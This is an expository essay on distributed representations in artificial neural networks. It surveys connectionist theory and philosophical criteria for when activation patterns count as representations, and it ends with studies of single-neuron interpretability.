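# Distributed representations in artificial neural networks as units of representation

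## What a distributed representation is, and in what sense it is a higher-level unit

In an artificial neural network, a distributed representation is a pattern of activity over many units that stands for a single item, where each of those units also takes part in the patterns for other items. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. The idea comes from connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models the mind with neural networks, and much of its vocabulary dates from the 1980s. It is still relevant because today's large language models also compute with long lists of numbers, many of which have no obvious meaning on their own. Anyone who wants to know what such a model represents has to decide whether to treat single numbers or patterns in the list as the representations.

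### Units, weights and activation patterns

A unit is an artificial neuron. It holds one number, its activation, and computes that number from the activations of the units that feed into it. Every connection between units has a weight, positive or negative. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives the usual rule: the influence of unit i on unit j is the activation of i times the weight of the connection from i to j. Unit j adds up these influences and puts the sum through a fixed function f, so that

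a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij a_i).

If two incoming activations are 1 and 0.5, and their weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 1.5. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Units are arranged in layers. Input units receive the data, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie between them. Training sets the weights. The most widely used supervised training method is backpropagation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry. In backpropagation, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the two closer. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. An activation pattern is the set of values of all the units in one layer, or at one position, at one moment. Written as a list, it is a vector, so one can measure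 how close two patterns are.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position, with thousands of numbers per position in a large model. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. At each position, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance and adds in a weighted average of information from them. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, using ordinary hidden units. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. An activation pattern in a transformer can therefore be the activations of the hidden units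 in one feed-forward layer or the values of the residual stream at one position.

### One unit per item, or one pattern per item

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard definitions of local and distributed representation. A network of n units, each either on or off, can represent n items if every item has its own unit, but up to 2^n if every item is a pattern across the units. The limit is 1,024 items for ten units and over a billion for thirty. In a network that used all of its patterns, flipping one unit would turn any item into another.

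Each unit in a large local scheme also conveys little information. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half. In a local scheme with a thousand equally frequent items, each unit is on one time in a thousand and conveys about 0.011 bits.

Hinton and colleagues also consider a less artificial case, encoding the position of a point in a space of k dimensions. Each of n units has a round zone of radius r and switches on whenever the point lies in that zone, and the zones overlap. As the point moves along a straight line, the pattern changes each time the line crosses the edge of a zone, and the line crosses every zone whose centre lies within r of it. The number of such centres grows with n and with the cross-section of a tube of radius r around the line, so accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1). If each unit instead has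 a small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius of the overlapping zones multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, so making each unit less specific makes the overall code more precise. This advantage depends on sparseness. If many points are present at once, each zone contains several of them and they can no longer be distinguished from the pattern.

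Whether a scheme is local or distributed depends on the items being considered. In a layer with one unit for each letter in each position of a word, the scheme is local for "c in first place", which has its own unit, but distributed for the word "cat", which is a pattern over three units that are each also used for other words. So it makes little sense to call a network distributed without saying what it is supposed to represent.

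### What similar patterns gain and what they cost

Patterns can be more or less similar, and a network responds similarly to similar patterns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do, although nobody trained it on gorillas.

Consider a network that represents apes with six on-off units. The first three are on for every ape, the fourth only for chimpanzees, the fifth only for gorillas and the sixth only for gibbons, so a chimpanzee is 111100, a gorilla 111010 and a gibbon 111001. All six feed an output unit that should reach 1 for an animal that likes onions, and all the weights start at zero. To teach the network that chimpanzees like onions, the training rule adds 0.25 to the weight from each of the four active units. The chimpanzee pattern then yields 1, and the gorilla pattern, which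 shares three of those units, yields 0.75. If gibbons turn out to dislike onions, and training continues on both facts until chimpanzees give 1 and gibbons give 0, the weight from each shared unit ends up at 1/7 and the weight from the chimpanzee unit at 4/7. The gorilla's score falls, as it should, to 3/7, or about 0.43.

None of this happens automatically in a local scheme, where a new fact about chimpanzees changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. The designer has to add another process, such as spreading activation from a concept to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues admit that the two schemes are then hard to distinguish, since thinking of a chimpanzee activates many units in both.

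This kind of generalisation is the same effect as interference. If only chimpanzees like onions, the gorilla's 0.75 is a mistake. Orthogonal patterns, which for on-off units are patterns that share no active units, would prevent both the mistake and the generalisation.

Patterns also interfere with each other when a network has to represent several items at once. Suppose one group of units represents horizontal position and another represents vertical position. A dot turns on one unit in each group. Two dots turn on two in each, and the same four units would be on if the dots swapped vertical positions. The pattern therefore doesn't record which horizontal position goes with which vertical position, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem. A conventional program avoids this problem by storing each pair of coordinates in its own record. A network can use a separate group of units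 for each role, or combine each item with its role in a single pattern, as tensor products do.

One might expect distributed patterns to fail altogether where similarity is no guide, as with the spelling and the meaning of short words: "cat" looks like "cot" and means nothing like it. Hinton and colleagues calculate that they need not. In their scheme each intermediate unit responds to a set of w words and supports every semantic feature that any of those words has. A feature becomes active only if all u of the active intermediate units support it. If a proportion p of all words have a given feature, the chance that it becomes active wrongly is

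[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

When five units are active and each represents a set of five words, the probability of wrongly activating a feature is about 7 per cent if a fifth of all words have that feature, and about one in ten million if one word in a hundred has it. The intermediate units can therefore each represent several words with little risk of error, provided that few words share each feature.

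They also trained a small network on this task, with 20 spellings, 20 intermediate units and randomly chosen meanings, until it produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Then they removed one intermediate unit. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, spread over several words. If each word had its own unit, removing one would have lost that word completely, causing 500 errors in 10,000 tests if all the words came up equally often. This gradual loss is called graceful degradation. The term describes the rate of errors better than the errors themselves. Of the 140 errors, 83 were the exact meaning of another word, so an observer who saw only the output could not have recognized them as errors.

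In a further test, Hinton and colleagues added noise to the connections, which cut performance from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, and then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved. This happened because every weight helps to encode every word. The pairings were random, so likeness between the words cannot explain it. Hinton and colleagues regard this recovery as a signature of distributed representation. The network was tiny, with only 20 words, and its designers chose its layout by hand. The results show that these properties can arise from distributed patterns, but not that they do so in any particular large model.

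### Treating the pattern as a primitive

So far we have treated the pattern as a way of encoding things. If we also call it a higher-level unit, we are claiming that we can describe what a network does by referring to its patterns, without mentioning the individual units.

Hinton and colleagues present distributed representations as a way to implement semantic networks (graphs of linked concepts) or production systems (collections of if-then rules) in parallel hardware, not as an alternative to them. But this implementation provides abilities that a more abstract theory can treat as primitive operations, which it uses without breaking them down, much as a programmer uses addition.

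One ability of distributed networks is content-addressable memory, the retrieval of an item from part of its description. People can quickly name an intelligent actor who is also a politician, often even when part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer stores items at addresses, and without the address it generally has to search. In a distributed network, the partial description is a partial pattern, and the interactions between units complete it. Other such abilities are automatic generalisation and selecting the rule that best fits the current situation. An abstract theory that assumed these abilities without some account of the level below would seem to be appealing to magic.

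Hinton and colleagues suggest, however, that higher-level descriptions may capture only the coarse features of what a network computes. This is because a network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, and a description in terms of selecting a single rule misses this.

Smolensky makes the caveat the central hypothesis of his approach, which he calls "subsymbolic". He distinguishes a conceptual level, whose elements are the concepts people consciously use to describe a task, from a subconceptual level, whose elements are the activations of single units. He hypothesizes that an entity with the meaning of a conscious concept is a complex pattern of activation over many units, and that each unit participates in many such patterns. The rules for units are simple and exact, but the interactions between patterns are not, and a theorist can usually compute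 them only approximately. A description at the conceptual level will therefore be incomplete, informal, or imprecise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes implementational connectionists, who think the brain's network runs a symbolic processor, from radical connectionists, who would drop symbolic processing from cognitive science. Smolensky fits neither description well. He wants to keep traditional concepts such as rules as higher-level approximations, but he writes that it would be a "genuine defeat" if networks turned out merely to implement symbolic programs that are exact and complete at the conceptual level. His view is closer to that of Hinton and colleagues than the word "implement" suggests, because they too expect the higher-level description to leave something out, although how much it leaves out remains in dispute.

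Smolensky says that he is formulating this position rather than arguing for it, and he is writing about human cognition, where the exact lower level was itself a hypothesis. An artificial network does have an exact lower level, because we can inspect its weights and update rule. Whether a description in terms of patterns can also be exact remains an open question, and the answer could differ between networks, or between tasks in one network.

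### Computing below the level that represents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The printed word "dog" is a vehicle made of ink, and its content has to do with dogs. The German word "Hund" is a different vehicle with the same content. In a local scheme the vehicle is a single unit, while in a distributed scheme it is a pattern, or perhaps some aspect of a pattern such as a direction.

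Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, draws a related contrast between the tokens that a computation operates on and the representations in the system. He was answering John Searle's argument that running a program can never be enough for understanding. In LISP, a programming language long used in symbolic AI, the tokens are also the representations. The atom ELEPHANT, for example, is an indivisible object of computation and also stands for elephants. In a distributed network, the computation operates on units and connections, but patterns over many units serve as the representations, so the level of computation lies below the level of representation. By this criterion, a network with one unit for each concept counts as symbolic, despite its architecture.

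A LISP atom is also a pattern, a string of bits in the machine, but Chalmers argues that its bits always move as a block and that any other string would serve equally well. If ELEPHANT is relabeled as APPLE, the program runs as before. In a network, every unit in the pattern has its own effects, so exchanging the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" will make the system malfunction, and trying to repair this by changing the weights will disturb all the other representations.

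The particular positions of the active units in a pattern are as arbitrary as the bits that encode an atomic symbol. If one shuffles all the hidden units and lets them keep their connections, every pattern changes but the network behaves exactly as before. The network depends on how its patterns relate to one another and to the weights, and swapping two patterns without changing anything else destroys those relations. One can refer to a pattern as a single unit, but one cannot treat it as a featureless label, because its internal structure determines which other patterns it resembles and what effects it has.

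Smolensky and Chalmers disagree about whether single units have meaning. Smolensky holds that a unit has a meaning finer than any everyday concept, while Chalmers holds that it has none. In Rumelhart and McClelland's model, which produces the past tense of English verbs, the pattern for "go" covers a very large number of features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky's description clearly fits this model better, because Rumelhart and McClelland took the features from linguistic theory. Hidden units that acquire their roles in training might fit either description, and one has to examine the network to find out.

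Chalmers later applied the contrast to language models in a short commentary, *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. He separates the claim that thought involves sentence-like structured representations from the stronger claim that thought is computation with those representations as its basic tokens. He accepts the first and rejects the second. A language model may represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of vectors, one for each word. The words are then discrete parts of the representation, but each vector is a pattern distributed over many units, and the processing happens among the individual units. Chalmers adds that the success of deep learning is strong evidence that such systems do not work by implementing a coarser symbolic algorithm. Success alone is limited support for that conclusion, because a network could perform well whether or not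 it implements such an algorithm. Experiments on its internal operations bear on the question more directly.

### Four things a representing system has to do

The classical account of what a system must be able to do with its representations comes from the symbolic tradition. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) define a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions and has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon hypothesize that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

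Distributed patterns do not meet this definition as it stands. Newell and Simon require that a symbol can designate any expression, but a pattern's make-up limits what it can usefully stand for. They also require expressions to persist until something changes or deletes them, but in the networks of Hinton and colleagues, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere, and the weights can only re-create it. Finally, they want room for an essentially unlimited number of expressions, which a fixed set of units with limited precision cannot provide.

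We can set aside the claim that only symbol systems are intelligent and still use Newell and Simon's account to list four things a system should be able to do with what it represents. Two of them are storage and manipulation, since Newell and Simon call the ability to store and manipulate symbols a structural requirement for intelligence. The other two, input and output, follow from designation, because a system's behaviour can depend on an object only if information about the object gets in, and the system can affect the object only if something comes out. For a neural network, we can therefore ask how information enters an activation pattern, how the network stores it, whether the network operates on the structure of its patterns, and how what the patterns represent affects the network's behaviour. All four questions assume that the pattern represents something. Chalmers left that open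 in 1992 by counting anything we interpret as a representation as one.

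## When an activation pattern counts as a representation

Under Chalmers's criterion, anything we interpret as a representation is one, so the criterion is easy to meet. Most researchers who claim that a layer represents something mean more than this, but they do not all mean the same thing. A small example helps to distinguish the meanings.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of pets into cats and dogs, and its last hidden layer has two units. Let s be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let t be 1 if the pet is indoors and −1 if it is outdoors, with cats and dogs equally likely to be in either place. After training, the first unit's activation is s + t and the second's is s − t. The output unit adds the two activations, which cancels t and leaves 2s, a positive number for cats and a negative one for dogs. A researcher who subtracts the second activation from the first gets 2t, and can therefore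 decode the setting from this layer without error, although nothing downstream uses it. Whether the layer represents the setting depends on the criterion for representation.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists often hold that a representation should in some way be useful to the system that has it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) divides this idea into four aspects. A state carries information about a feature of the world if it depends statistically on that feature. The information is useful if it matters to the system's goals. It is in a usable format if later parts of the system could extract it. The system uses the state if the state causally affects what happens downstream.

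A state can have some of these properties without the others. A rat's brain may clearly encode the texture of a maze's walls, but that information is of little use to a rat looking for food unless it wants to climb out. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object the animal is looking at. That information is useful for many tasks, but its format makes it hard to extract. The same cup produces very different signals as it turns, moves or falls into shadow, so no simple rule applied to those signals can identify cups. Later visual areas convert the signals into a format in which a simple rule works.

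Through this conversion, the visual system increases the amount of information in a usable format. It cannot increase the total amount of information because, by a theorem of information theory, processing a signal can preserve or destroy the information in it but never add any. The conversion would therefore be puzzling if representations were only carriers of information.

Researchers usually test for a usable format with a linear probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A single unit can do roughly the same in one step. But a more complicated procedure could recover the object's identity from the retina, as the rest of the animal's visual system does. So whether a format is usable depends on what reads it. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone who has the key.

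In the pet classifier, the layer carries complete information about the setting, which can be extracted with just a subtraction. This information does not help distinguish cats from dogs, and the network does not use it. If an engineer later retrained the output unit to sort photographs by setting, the information would become useful without any change in the layer. Real networks also encode properties they were not trained to output. Baker and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained only to name objects. A linear probe could recover an object's pose from the classifier's middle layers, but not from its input or output. The network may still use the pose, because separating pose from identity may be part of how it identifies the object.

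### What follows from each conception

Baker and colleagues sort existing uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the system must use the state. They do not rank the levels, because each suits different research.

At Level 1, a computer scientist can call a hidden layer a representation of the input and study its mathematical properties without a dispute over the word. But a great many other things also count as representations at this level. A heart rate represents excitement, green leaves represent past sunlight, and a cause represents its effect as much as the reverse. Level 1 also doesn't determine which one thing a representation is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one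 carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so it represents all three. Misrepresentation is also impossible at Level 1. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual system contains as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

At Level 2, a researcher can show that a layer contains the information a task requires, in a form the next layer could use. This explains how the system could perform the task, but it cannot establish that the next layer uses the information. The explanation also depends on the researcher's choice of task and probe.

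That requires evidence about causes. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system may carry information about the motion. Neuroscientists single out one area, MT, because altering its activity alters the monkey's judgement. Even this evidence does not settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls its attacks on prey, but they still disagree about whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but does not yet understand.

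The pet classifier's last hidden layer represents the setting at Level 1 and, if a usable format is enough, at Level 2, but not at Level 3. These verdicts are easy to confuse. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and none did the reverse. The poll was informal, but it gives readers a reason to check whether a published claim about representation rests on evidence that the representation is used, even when the author clearly believes it is.

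### The disjunction problem

A representation can be wrong, as when someone misremembers a past summer. Tree rings also carry information about past summers, but they cannot be wrong about them. A theory of representation therefore has to explain error, which it cannot do with correlation alone.

Suppose a state normally occurs when a dog is in view, but a dog-like cat in poor light also produces it. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "dog or dog-like cat" and is correct both times, even though we would like to say that it means "dog" and that the cat causes a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. More data will not solve it, because every new kind of input that produces the state becomes part of what the state means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that the causal chain from the dog to the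 state also has many links, including the light that the dog reflects and the image on the retina. Correlation gives no reason to choose the dog, rather than one of these links, as what the state represents.

Baker and colleagues use objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets, to illustrate how a response can count as an error. They suppose that the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, responds in exactly the same way to these objects. (Actual recordings show differences.) At Level 1, the region then represents "face or face-like object" and never makes a mistake. At Level 2, one can assume that the region's task is to identify other people, which makes its response to an outlet an error. An assumption about format can also yield errors. If only a curved boundary separates the patterns for faces from those for face-like objects, a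 linear probe will classify some outlets as faces, even though the patterns contain the information to tell them apart. In both cases, the standard of correctness comes from something added to the correlations, either a task or a method of reading out the patterns.

### Function and the downstream consumer

Philosophers who follow Ruth Millikan look for this standard in a state's function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. Similarly, a state means "dog" if states of its kind persisted because they helped animals deal with dogs. Landau and Keren stress the role of the consumers, the parts of the system that respond to the state. If the response is to run away, it succeeds because it takes the animal away from a dog. Running from a cat gains nothing, and the image on the retina isn't what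 makes running worthwhile, so this account rules out both the cat and the intermediate links in the causal chain as what the state means.

An artificial network has no evolutionary history, but training gives it a history of another kind, by adjusting its weights in whatever direction reduces errors. Nicholas Shea holds that functions can come from learning, design and patterns of success that stabilise over time, as well as from evolution. This matters for Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact molecular copy of a person assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If content requires an evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, although it behaves just as the person would. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but on his view it would acquire functions, and so content, as it dealt with the world.

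Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, makes a similar appeal to training. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda can lead a network to classify it as a gibbon. Poldrack argues that this is an error because we know the network was trained to minimise errors in classifying objects, and by that objective "gibbon" is the wrong answer. Poldrack is replying to the possible objection that the state responsible means "gibbon or altered panda", so that there is no error.

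This works well for the output, where training compares the network's answer with a label, but it is less decisive for hidden layers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions networks that tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose that a hidden state responds to snow and contributes to the answer "wolf". When the network sees a husky in the snow, we could say that the state wrongly represents a wolf, or that it correctly represents snow and the error arises in later units. Training preserved the state because of its effect on the answer, which fits both descriptions. For language models, the training objective is also an odd standard of truth, because a model makes no error by that standard when it correctly predicts the next token of a falsehood that somebody wrote.

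In the pet classifier, the difference between the two units has no consumer and the network's success doesn't depend on it, so on these theories it has no content. Baker and colleagues define a user broadly, as whatever process or entity the state feeds into in performing a task, and they allow for users outside the system, so the researcher who decodes the setting could count as a consumer. The state would then represent the setting for the researcher, but that wouldn't explain how the network sorts pets.

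### Structural resemblance

Paul Churchland first proposed that a pattern's content depends on its exact position in activation space, with each unit measuring one property. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two brains have the same connections, so two people who share a thought will hardly ever share a pattern. Two networks with different numbers of units cannot share a pattern at all. Churchland then proposed that content depends on the positions of patterns relative to one another. For example, if the pattern for orange lies closer to the pattern for red than to the pattern for blue, this reflects the fact that orange is more similar to red than to blue.

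Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold a similar view and call the relation second-order resemblance. On a weather map, for example, closely spaced lines represent a steep gradient in air pressure. The relations between the lines match relations between pressures, even though the lines themselves have no air pressure.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested this idea on about 900 small networks, each with one hidden layer. For each category a network had learned, he averaged the hidden patterns to get a prototype. He then measured the distances between each network's prototypes and correlated them with the corresponding distances in another network. If the distances between three prototypes are 1, 1 and 2 in one network and 3, 3 and 6 in another, the correlation is 1, even if the networks have different numbers of units. A correlation near 0 means that distances in one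 network are no guide to distances in the other.

Some of the networks learned to recognise people from photographs, using one collection with 10 people and another with 15. The average correlations for the two collections were 0.81 and 0.82 among networks with 80 hidden units, and 0.07 for both among networks with 5 to 25. The small networks also recognised faces accurately, and each placed photographs of the same person close together. But they differed in which people they placed near each other. Even for the larger networks, Townsend could not say whether the arrangement matched human judgements about which faces look alike.

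The colour networks gave much more uniform results. Their inputs were measurements of the light that coloured chips reflect at each wavelength, and they learned to sort the chips by hue, lightness or saturation. Between networks with the same task, the prototype distances correlated at 0.92 to 0.98. They also correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours that aims to capture human judgements. Townsend used this system in place of human subjects. The training data had a separate label for each hue and did not specify that yellow lies between red and green.

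Some of this structure was already in the input light. When Townsend averaged the raw inputs for each category, the distances between those averages correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances in the hidden layer. But the task also mattered, because networks that sorted the same chips differently had much less similar hidden layers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.57 across all patterns.

These results support structural resemblance for colour, though O'Brien and Opie supervised the thesis. The small face networks are harder to explain this way, because they recognised people without sharing an arrangement of categories. If content depends on how the categories are arranged, two networks that recognise the same person equally well represent that person differently. An earlier proposal of Shea's, which Townsend also discusses, fits these networks better. Shea treats a cluster of patterns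 as the vehicle, and its content is the category with which it is most strongly associated, regardless of where the other clusters lie.

Correlations between distances also don't show that anything downstream uses those distances. In the pet classifier, the four kinds of photograph form a square, with an indoor cat as far from an outdoor cat as from an indoor dog, so the layer's geometry matches setting as closely as it matches species. If resemblance is enough for representation, the layer represents both. Townsend accepts that networks can have "unexploited" content of some kind, but anyone who doesn't must also require that the resemblance be used.

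The same limit applies to a more ambitious claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, different models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow because they all approximate the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity in how two models organise their inputs doesn't settle what either model represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that corrected for chance similarities, which become more common in larger models. After the correction, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although some agreement in local structure remained.

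### More than a causal relay

The philosopher William Ramsey argues that a state counts as a representation only if it meets a "job description", which means it must play a role that we understand better by calling it a representation than by calling it a causal relay. When somebody presses a doorbell, a current makes it ring, and we can explain the ringing completely as a chain of causes. The same may be true of a state inside a network. Poldrack gives the example of beta cells in the pancreas, which respond reliably to blood sugar with electrical activity strikingly like that of neurons. Few philosophers would say that these cells, which are receptors, represent blood sugar as a thought represents its object.

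Poldrack argues that the learned states of image classifiers, like those of the visual cortex, do meet the job description of a representation. Their organisation matches that of the visible world, in which edges make up parts and parts make up objects. They can misrepresent, as in the panda example. They can also have their usual effects when their usual cause is absent. For example, when researchers stimulated chosen neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as if it saw something that was not there.

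He adds that any system that behaves intelligently must have such states. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are about 256^1,500,000 possible photographs of that size. No system could memorise the right response to each, so an intelligent system has to exploit regularities in the world, such as the fact that nearby points tend to belong to the same thing.

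The reply is only partly convincing. Poldrack's evidence that states can work without their usual cause comes from animals, not from artificial networks. And a series of well-chosen filters could exploit regularities in the world even if each filter were only a relay. Poldrack also points out that networks trained only to recognise objects can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, with early layers matching early areas and later layers matching later ones. This is good evidence that the two systems have similar states, but a sceptic could argue that the states in both are only relays.

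Comparing networks gives a better answer to Ramsey. Two networks with different weights and different numbers of units may sort photographs in the same way. A purely causal account of them would be two long lists of different numbers. As Townsend reports, Shea requires that an account in terms of representations apply to both networks and help explain why they succeed on new inputs. Where such an account exists, it adds information that the separate causal accounts lack. This argument does not support counting the pet classifier's record of the setting as a representation. That record is not even a relay, because the network does not pass it on to anything.

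### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben makes the demand for a role testable. He proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The first is coactivation, which means that the part becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept. The second is functional role, which means that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben mainly uses these conditions to question claims about single units, but they also apply to patterns because he allows a part to be any combination of variables.

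In the pet classifier, the difference between the two units coactivates with "indoors" but has no functional role. If one sets the difference to zero while keeping the sum the same, the output does not change. If one instead switches off the first unit, the output becomes s − t, so an outdoor cat scores 2 and an indoor cat scores 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time might therefore conclude that the network uses the indoor or outdoor setting, when the setting affects the output only because switching off a unit stops it from cancelling out.

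Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, traces much of the confusion to two senses of the word "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, representations are internal mechanisms with identifiable effects on behaviour. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a representation is something that resembles, corresponds to or denotes a target, as a scale model resembles a bridge. Duede considers it trivial that networks have representations in the functional sense. That may be true of networks in general, but the pet classifier shows that it is not trivial to claim that a particular state is a representation in this sense.

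Duede grants that a network represents its target in the relational sense, because its inputs and outputs stand for measured quantities. But he sees no good evidence that the units and weights in between stand for individual aspects of the target. He compares the network to a highly idealised model, such as a simulation of a fluid on a grid in discrete time steps. Such a model can reproduce the large-scale flow, but it would be a mistake to infer the properties of a real fluid from the model's parts. One of his reasons is that every unit takes part in encoding everything. Retraining the network, or adding one example to its training data, changes what each unit contributes, so there is little reason to expect a unit to have a definite meaning.

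This argument is stronger against fixed meanings for units than against meanings for patterns. Townsend's colour networks started from different random weights and had different numbers of hidden units. Although the units changed with each training, the distances between prototypes were nearly the same across networks, up to scale. These networks were tiny, however, and colours have an unusually simple geometry, so Duede's caution may still be right for much of what a large network encodes.

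### Conditional probabilities and concept proxies

Some researchers doubt that networks represent concepts at all. Freiesleben and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks represent only conditional probabilities. They reason from the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, which determines the ideal output. If X is the input, Y is the correct answer and the loss is the squared error, the ideal output is E[Y | X], the average value of Y given the input. If the loss counts every misclassification equally, the ideal output is the most probable class given the input. Both follow from P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input. A network that does its task well therefore approximates something derived from these probabilities, and its training objective is not defined in terms of concepts.

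All of this concerns what a network computes, but not how. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a particular photograph shows a cat. It has almost certainly never processed that exact photograph before, so it has to rely on how the photograph resembles others and how it differs from them. One network might use ears and whiskers, and another the texture of fur and the furniture in the background, yet both could produce nearly the same probabilities on ordinary photographs. Claims about representation are about this difference in how the networks reach their estimates, so saying that both only estimate probabilities does not address them.

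The evidence about what networks rely on is mixed. Engineers routinely adapt a network from one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental features of the original data. Been Kim and colleagues found that an image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, as a person might. But placing a small printed patch next to any object can make a classifier label the object a toaster, which no person would do. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people lack, such as textures that reliably accompany an object but that people ignore.

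Florian Boge is a more moderate sceptic. According to Freiesleben, Boge holds that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. The toaster patch fits this description well. A proxy would still be a representation by most of the criteria above, because it carries information, later layers use it and it can be wrong, but Boge denies that its content is the human concept.

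A state can fall short of the concept to a greater or lesser degree. Freiesleben makes a similar point about people, saying that a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. For a network, one can ask in how many contexts a state plays the right role. A state that stands for pandas, for example, should depend more on the animal's shape than on the texture of its fur, and noise too faint to see should not displace it. The pet classifier does not have even a proxy for "indoors", because the difference between its two units plays no role in any context.

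## Which patterns are the units: neurons, directions, subspaces or regions

The criteria for representation apply to any part of a network, so they do not determine which parts to examine. In the pet classifier, neither hidden unit alone is enough to tell a cat from a dog, because each is at 0 for some cats and some dogs, but their sum is enough. A larger network offers far more choices of what to examine. Early studies of image classifiers mostly examined single units, which are easy to list and test.

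### Single neurons

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method that treats channels as units and compares them with concepts that people have marked in photographs. A channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its activations form a map of where it responds. Annotators had outlined colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects. For each channel, Bau and colleagues compared the areas of strongest activation with the areas outlined for a concept. Their score, intersection over union, is the area in both divided by the area in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

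They found matching channels for every type of concept, and more of them in deeper and wider networks. Replacing the channels with rotated mixtures of channels made the matches worse, which suggests that the individual channels had some special status.

The matches were weak, however, as Freiesleben points out. A channel counted as representing a concept if it scored 0.04, which two areas of the same size reach when they overlap by about 8 per cent. Even the best published examples scored only about 0.3. In ResNet, which Bau and colleagues considered the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, though up to 37 units matched "airplane".

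A match shows coactivation but not functional role, so a follow-up study in 2018 removed units. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on particular classes fell by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on ResNet's ability to recognise airplanes. This is a guess, and it could be wrong if the units are redundant. Removing any one of them might then have little effect, while removing all 37 could still make the network fail.

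In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks benefit from class-selective units, which respond systematically differently to some classes than to others. If networks relied on having a unit for each concept, this selectivity should help them. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised it. According to Freiesleben, penalising selectivity could even improve accuracy, while rewarding it reduced accuracy. In a follow-up, penalising selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, although rewarding it could help against some deliberate attacks. So a network can do without highly selective units, though it may still use the ones it has. The experiments leave open whether units for curves or textures, rather than for whole classes, are useful.

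The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, by contrast, argued in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017) against the view that networks store all knowledge in distributed form. He cited dozens of studies in which deep networks had developed highly selective units. He and his colleagues had also found such units in small networks that modelled short-term memory. Networks trained to recall single items learned distributed patterns, while those trained to recall sequences learned units that each stood for a single item.

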